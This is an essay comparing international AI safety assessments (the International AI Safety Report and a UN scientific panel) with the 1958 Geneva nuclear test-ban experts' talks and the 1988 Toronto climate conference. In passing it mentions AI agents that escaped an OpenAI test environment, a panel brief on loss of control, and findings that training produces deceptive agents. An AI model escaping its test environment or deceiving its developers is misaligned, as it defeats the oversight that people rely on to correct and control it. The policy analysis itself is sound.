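| Mandate | Summit agreement of 2023; Britain commissioned the chair | General Assembly resolution of 2025, adopted without a vote |
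| Capacity of participants | Independent writers; countries nominate the advisers, many of them officials | 40 members in a personal capacity |
| Endorsement | Forewords by British, French and Indian ministers; a disclaimer on behalf of all governments | Support from the Secretary-General; a similar disclaimer |
| Follow-through | Singapore built its first Consensus on it | A place on the Global Dialogue's agenda; Singapore's leaders cite it |

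Both bodies have a far stronger mandate than the Singapore meetings. The UN panel's is the strongest, because every member state had the chance to object to the resolution and none asked for a vote. Its mandate also creates duties that a hosted meeting can't impose. The panel's report must be presented at the Dialogue every year, whether or not the governments attending like it.

The capacity in which participants serve adds little weight to either assessment. At least a dozen of the 30 country nominees in the first Safety Report worked for ministries or government agencies, including Denise Wong of Singapore's IMDA. But the nominees only advise, and the second edition emphasises that they gave "technical feedback only".

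Government endorsement of these assessments is weaker than their mandates suggest. Ministers who write a foreword at least associate themselves with the text, which no government outside Singapore did for the Singapore Consensus. An Australian ministry's web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, also publishes the second edition and names the country's adviser. But none of this commits a government to the findings or to a particular policy response. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, jointly introduced the first edition as a foundation for the Paris summit, and a few weeks later Kyle's government refused to sign the summit's declaration.

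Although 117 countries voted for the UN panel's members, that vote does not show that they accept what the members later wrote. Guterres strongly supported the September brief, according to dpa-AFX, and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, but he does not speak for member states.

The clearest result of the government-mandated Safety Report is the Singapore Consensus, a government-hosted research agenda. On the available evidence, the report has not led to a rule. The UN panel has had less time to influence policy. Singapore's proposal for an incident-reporting pilot may owe something to the panel's September brief, where the panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Wong gave nearly the same reason five weeks later and named the panel. However, the OECD's secretary-general had been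 asking for incident reports since February.

The leaders' call appeared on the same day as the brief, so the panel probably did not cause it, though the leaders may have seen drafts.

### States and the choice of members

Critics can point out that governments help choose the scientists. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the Russian nominee, who its representative said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against the Russian nominee alone.

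The rules on conflicts of interest only partly address this concern. Candidates must disclose their interests, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures or disqualify a candidate because of them. The limit of two members per nationality helps more, because it caps each country at a twentieth of the seats. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Hoda Heidari, whom the panel lists under Iran, worked at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States when she helped write the first Safety Report.

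A further reply is that governments choose the panel's members but don't approve its text. The panel's secretariat states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the panel's wording and approve its reports, by a two-thirds majority if necessary, to encourage political buy-in. If governments had controlled such a council, they might have removed the sentence about safeguards unravelling, but if they had approved it, they would have found it much harder to ignore.

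States keep some influence over the panel's future. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, plus any voluntary contributions. If the panel offended many governments, they could narrow its mandate or reduce its funding. The members know this, but nothing they have published so far suggests that it has made them timid.

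The Safety Report has the opposite weakness. Bengio's control of the text limits government influence, but a sceptical minister could dismiss the report as the work of a man with well-known views. To guard against this, the report uses a wide range of reviewers, including some who think loss of control is unlikely, and gives its advisers the right to have their dissent printed.

### A yearly report in a field that moves monthly

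The more practical objection is that these reports are slow. The first Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before its release in January, OpenAI published test results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio, like many experts, had thought out of reach. He had to add a note at the front telling readers to keep these results in mind throughout.

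The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the figure in a yearly report would be three to eight times too low by the time the next edition appeared.

Both bodies responded by publishing more often. The Safety Report had two updates between its full editions, the first of which, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October 2025. The UN panel publishes thematic briefs, and its brief on loss of control appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The panel's publications show signs of haste. It released that brief as an "advance unedited version", and its press release quotes the same sentence from Lu twice. In July the members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with their own report, presumably meaning "unanimous".

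Faster assessments would not have helped much if nobody acted on earlier warnings. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the main new risk since the report's first edition was agents that run for long periods, hold login credentials, go online and interact with each other. That is a fair description of what escaped from OpenAI's test environment a few months later.

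### Without American support

The United States asked for the recorded vote on the UN panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

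The complaint about regulation is literally wrong, since the panel is not allowed even to recommend rules. But the panel is attached to a process that could eventually lead to them. After the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the Dialogue's co-chairs are due to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, taking earlier summaries into account. An American official who wants no international AI rules has reason to object early, before a scientific consensus makes objecting harder.

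American withdrawal matters more in AI than it would in most fields. The panel's July report cites recent estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A finding that training methods produce deceptive agents applies mostly to American companies, whose government is now the least inclined to adopt it.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can both publish without American consent, and both still include American scientists. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second Safety Report. This participation keeps the science sound, and the companies can still act on the findings voluntarily, but it does not replace a government that could require them to.

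## Two older cases with known outcomes: Geneva 1958 and Toronto 1988

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI are too new for anyone to know what governments will do with their findings, but the outcomes of two older meetings are known. In Geneva in 1958, governments of East and West sent scientists to judge whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. In Toronto in 1988, Canada hosted scientists and officials who asked the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth.

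### A political quarrel becomes a technical question

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had turned many people against nuclear testing, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to end it. The Americans feared secret Soviet tests and wanted a working inspection system before any agreement. The Soviets wanted to stop the tests first and suspected that inspectors would be spies. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first replied that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but accepted a month later.

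Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical side of the talks, point out that the two governments never agreed on the meeting's purpose. Soviet officials regarded it as a formality before a treaty, while American officials wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Eisenhower had allowed both readings by calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect".

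The participants were official delegates. According to Barth's 1998 article *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American team reflected a split in Washington, with one opponent of a ban (Ernest Lawrence), one moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a neutral chairman (James Fisk). Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect the team to need political guidance. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who could give such guidance on the spot.

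The Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. Scoville reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that they then asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and accepted that the scientists would discuss only how to detect tests.

### About 170 posts and a five-kiloton limit

Most tests were fairly easy to detect. Explosions in the air or the sea produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. A deep underground explosion produces only seismic waves, which can be mistaken for those of an earthquake.

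The scientists had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. The scientists decided that at least five well-placed stations had to record this first movement clearly. Small explosions produce weak waves, so identifying them requires more stations, placed closer together.

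Western scientists calculated that a worldwide network would need about 650 stations to identify explosions of one kiloton, about a fifteenth the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. The West then suggested a threshold of five kilotons instead, and William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, about 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. By Scoville's account, the Soviet scientists thought 130 stations would be enough for five kilotons but accepted the Western figure just before the meeting ended. Newspaper reports, such as the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, gave a total of 170 to 180 posts, which matches the land posts and ships combined.

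The scientists expected this network to identify only a small share of one-kiloton explosions, but about 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events of that size a year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. In the worst case, they would have to drill many hundreds of feet for a sample of radioactive rock. The scientists agreed on the principle of inspection but not on who would order one. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

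Scoville was impressed by how much the Soviet delegates conceded. They accepted 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more staff, and occasional flights over their country with foreign observers on board. He concluded that they wanted an agreement and would therefore yield to a sound technical argument. He may have been right about that summer, but these were political concessions by a government, so the report the scientists signed was already partly a diplomatic bargain.

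### Ten weeks to the talks, and new data soon after

The conference ended on 21 August with a unanimous finding that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within the limits the scientists had described. The next day Eisenhower proposed that test-ban negotiations start on 31 October, and offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. Khrushchev disliked the conditions but accepted the date, and the talks opened on time, ten weeks after the conference ended. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how the nuclear powers tested as much as they could in the interval. The last American test took place shortly before midnight on 30 October.

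No text by AI scientists has had an effect this quickly. The Geneva scientists had a great advantage because their governments had already named the ban they might accept and said that verification was the obstacle. The scientists' finding removed Washington's stated reason for refusing to negotiate a ban, although they never recommended one.

The finding rested on very little evidence. When the scientists met, their only data from an underground nuclear explosion came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test. The United States rushed through several more underground tests in October, but by Richards and Zavales's count only two produced data good enough to judge the network. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the 170 posts would reliably identify explosions of about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon told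 Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, about 30 times the Geneva estimate, would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

The Soviet government had already based its position on the report. Its draft treaty relied on the Geneva network, and Khrushchev had claimed that the scientists had proved him right. For months its diplomats refused to consider the new data, arguing that the American seismographs differed from the type the scientists had specified. Fedorov later told his American colleagues that their joint report, unlike the Bible, was not open to many interpretations.

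This was an odd claim for a scientist to make about a finding, but it made sense for a negotiator. The Soviet side had accepted foreign staff and inspections in exchange for this particular network, and the Americans now wanted a much larger one. Jacobson and Stein partly blame Washington for proposing the conference without working out what it would do if the findings proved inconvenient.

### Scientists divided by nationality

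The two governments sent their experts back to Geneva in November 1959. This time, according to Barth, the experts disagreed along national lines on almost everything, including the quality of an instrument.

Their main dispute concerned the conversion of an explosion's yield into seismic magnitude, the scale on which scientists compare earthquakes. Using the same tests, the two sides arrived at different formulas, where *M* is magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

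- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

A one-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. The two formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement was greatest over the small explosions that a country trying to cheat would choose.

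The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions and the stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The American scientists used all the data. Both choices could be defended on technical grounds, and each side got the result its government wanted without having to invent anything.

The quarrel was technical as well as political. The Americans also presented a theory that a bomb in a huge underground cavity could produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Albert Latter, who opposed a ban, presented it with Hans Bethe, who had argued for one for years. Soviet experts first replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal, and later admitted that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that".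 The meeting ended without a joint statement, and the three delegations attached their separate views to the report.

The American revision proved much less accurate than the original report. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958, if built, would have performed far better than governments then thought necessary.

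### The ban that governments did sign

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban treaty in Moscow in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could mostly detect from outside each other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and governments carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

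The scientific dispute was only one reason for the gap. Jacobson and Stein think that political and military conservatism in both countries may have prevented a full ban. Each side also relied on the 1958 report when it suited its position, and by 1962 they had swapped arguments. The Soviet Union now said that detection had improved so much that each country's own instruments were enough, while the Western powers cited the report as proof that an international system was needed.

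The experience also made American officials wary of formal scientific meetings. In 1962 the Kennedy administration decided not to ask for another technical working group, because it doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in one. Instead, it sent scientists to Geneva to explain the evidence informally to delegates from neutral countries, and they gradually won many of them over.

The failure did have one benefit, which was more money for research. The US government was spending about $0.7 million a year on seismology when an American panel, appointed to deal with the new data, recommended about $18 million. Congress provided roughly the recommended amount, which paid for a network of some 125 standard seismic stations around the world. The stations later helped geologists work out how continents move. Governments funded this research because they needed the answer to a particular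 question in a negotiation, and a list of research priorities like the Singapore Consensus doesn't give them the same reason to pay.

A comprehensive test ban finally reached an agreed text in 1996. Its seismic network has 170 stations.

### What Geneva can and cannot teach about AI

The Geneva scientists had a mandate from the governments that would have to keep any agreement, and their report was endorsed within days. But this meant they could no longer correct the report without appearing to go back on a deal. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, stayed open to revision.

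The Geneva case also shows how a risk threshold can mislead. In 1960 both sides were willing to consider banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales, that magnitude turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmitted waves better. The limit would have constrained the Soviet Union far more than anyone realised. A score on an AI test is likewise an indirect measure of danger, and the same score may indicate different levels of danger in two models trained in different ways.

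The analogy fails on detection. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect an underground explosion whether or not the country responsible cooperates. An AI system that deceives its developer inside a data centre produces no such signal abroad, so verification would depend much more on access that companies and governments can refuse. Nuclear tests were also conducted by a few governments that could order their own laboratories to stop, whereas companies own most advanced AI. In 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had proposed an AI prohibition that lacked only a means of verification.

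### From Villach to Toronto

No treaty talks were scheduled to follow the climate scientists' early meetings. In 1980, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin chaired one in Villach, Austria, where participants warned of potentially serious effects and called for urgent research. Few people saw the results. According to Connect4Climate (2018), Bolin and others talked on the train home about needing something bigger.

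In October 1985, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions invited experts back to Villach. BBC World Service's *How the IPCC was formed* (2014) counts 89 scientists. Maunder, who attended, recalls about a hundred from 30 countries in *Climate Change 2019 and Villach 1985*, and stresses that they came as experts and did not represent their organisations. *Villach Konferenz Ereignis*, an entry by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), records their warning that warming in the first half of the 21st century could be greater than any in human history.

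The science had changed little since 1980, but the group was more authoritative. Its members were also readier to draw political conclusions, partly because governments had just shown in talks on the ozone layer that they could act on an environmental threat. The International Science Council says the meeting sparked the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. So scientists acting in a personal capacity, at a meeting hosted by UN agencies and no national government, obtained one of the most influential mandates governments have ever given scientists.

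Canada held its conference in Toronto from 27 to 30 June 1988, during a record heat wave. It worked with WMO and UNEP, and the title page of the proceedings, WMO's *The Changing Atmosphere*, lists all three. More than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries attended. Unlike the Singapore meetings, the Toronto conference included policy. Participants called for a framework convention and a World Atmosphere Fund, partly funded by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries. They also called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, "as an initial goal", according to a summary from the Asian Development Bank.

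### Where the 20 per cent came from

The 20 per cent target was apparently a compromise. According to All Our Yesterdays' *Changing Atmosphere conference in Toronto*, a brief entry on a climate-history blog, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wanted industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 50 per cent, and participants lowered this to 20. That is thin evidence, and the two demands were not directly comparable. The NGOs asked developed nations to halve their use of fossil fuels by 2015, according to a newspaper report from the time quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *Thirty five years ago, on this day, June 28, 1988, NGOs suggested* (2023). At a steady pace, that would have meant a cut of about 31 per cent by 2005. The Toronto target was therefore roughly two-thirds as ambitious for rich countries, but it applied to the whole world.

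UPEI's *Reflections on the Toronto Conference*, a retrospective written 25 years later, describes the 20 per cent cut as a first step towards a much larger one, which others would set after more research and debate. The participants did not present 20 per cent as enough to make the climate safe, and they agreed on it without having agreed on a final target.

Toronto is the clearest evidence that a government-hosted meeting of scientists can make firm demands. Canada invited officials and considered the politics, but still published an emissions target with a deadline. The target was milder than a prohibition, since countries could go on emitting, but a government could visibly fail to meet it. The difference from Singapore may be due to scope, because the Toronto participants had come to discuss policy and NGOs were there to push for more.

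### Why the number bound nobody

The conference was not a negotiation, so its participants could not commit their governments. They addressed their appeal to almost everyone, including governments, UN agencies, industry, universities and individuals. They did not divide the 20 per cent global cut among countries, so even a willing government could not have worked out its share from the statement. For example, if industrialised countries produced two-thirds of the world's emissions and all other countries held theirs steady, the industrialised countries would have had to cut theirs by 30 per cent to achieve the global cut.

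As host, Canada had its ambassador to the UN, L. Yves Fortier, send the statement to the Secretary-General. His covering letter, *Letter dated 21 September 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (Fortier, 1988), also announced a meeting of legal and policy experts in Ottawa the following February to discuss a framework convention. Neither step amounted to endorsement by other governments.

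At Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989, ministers asked the new climate panel, the IPCC, to study whether targets such as Toronto's 20 per cent cut by 2005 were feasible. In its first assessment, the IPCC (1990) listed the request as "unfinished business" and hoped to complete the work before the Second World Climate Conference in November 1990.

At the Second World Climate Conference, scientists and ministers produced separate texts. The scientists wrote in their *Conference Statement* that remaining uncertainties "must not be the basis for deferring societal responses". The ministers, from 137 states and the European Community, bargained over whether to set targets and whether to mention carbon dioxide specifically. Their declaration contained no internationally agreed targets, according to *The Second World Climate Conference*, an account by the secretariat of the UN climate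 convention.

Individual countries could still adopt 20 per cent as a national goal, and a few did. But the global figure had disappeared from the negotiations by the time 154 countries signed the UN's climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The Toronto participants had asked for a framework convention and got one in four years. Industrialised countries accepted binding limits only in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which aimed at an average cut of about 5 per cent by 2008–2012. World emissions rose, and All Our Yesterdays gives the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as roughly 353 parts per million in June 1988 and 423 in 2023.

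The framework convention that Balakrishnan suggested for AI could take a similar course.

### Approving a summary line by line

WMO and UNEP made the climate panel intergovernmental, though they could have set it up as a committee of independent scientists. According to *Origin and Design*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on the panel's origins, this gave policymakers a direct way to influence its work.

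That influence is strongest over the summaries. Scientists write the long reports, and governments accept them as a whole without editing the chapters. Government delegates meet the authors, go through the draft of the short summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, and approve its wording by consensus. The authors can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. A government can therefore get a sentence softened, shortened or removed, but it cannot easily make the scientists state something false.

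Because the panel avoids recommendations, it uses conditional sentences. For example, it might write that emissions fall by half by a given year in scenarios that keep warming below two degrees, but it would not write that countries must halve their emissions by that year. The conditional sentence contains the same number, and a government that has already accepted the two-degree limit can hardly ignore it, while a government that rejects the limit can still approve the sentence.

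Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the IPCC as having to balance sound science with political acceptability. The political process gives it unusually strong endorsement, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to call that sentence alarmist a month later. Governments do not approve the text of the UN panel on AI, so its reports do not constrain them in this way.

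The Toronto statement made a demand, while the IPCC summaries avoid making any, although governments were involved in both. Canada only hosted the Toronto meeting, and other governments did not have to accept its statement. The IPCC's member governments must approve every line of its summaries, and few would approve a demand on themselves.

This procedure would be hard to copy for AI. Line-by-line approval takes days of meetings after years of drafting, which is tolerable for a climate that changes over decades, but even the yearly AI assessments go out of date quickly. Governments also hold most of the facts about their own countries' emissions, while most of the facts about AI models belong to the companies that make them, which would have no part in approving the text.

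The Toronto demand has no close equivalent in AI either. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so scientists in different countries can agree on what a percentage cut means even when they disagree about who should make it. AI researchers have no common unit of danger. Computing power comes closest, because officials can count chips, but a 20 per cent cut in it could leave the most dangerous system untouched, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation.
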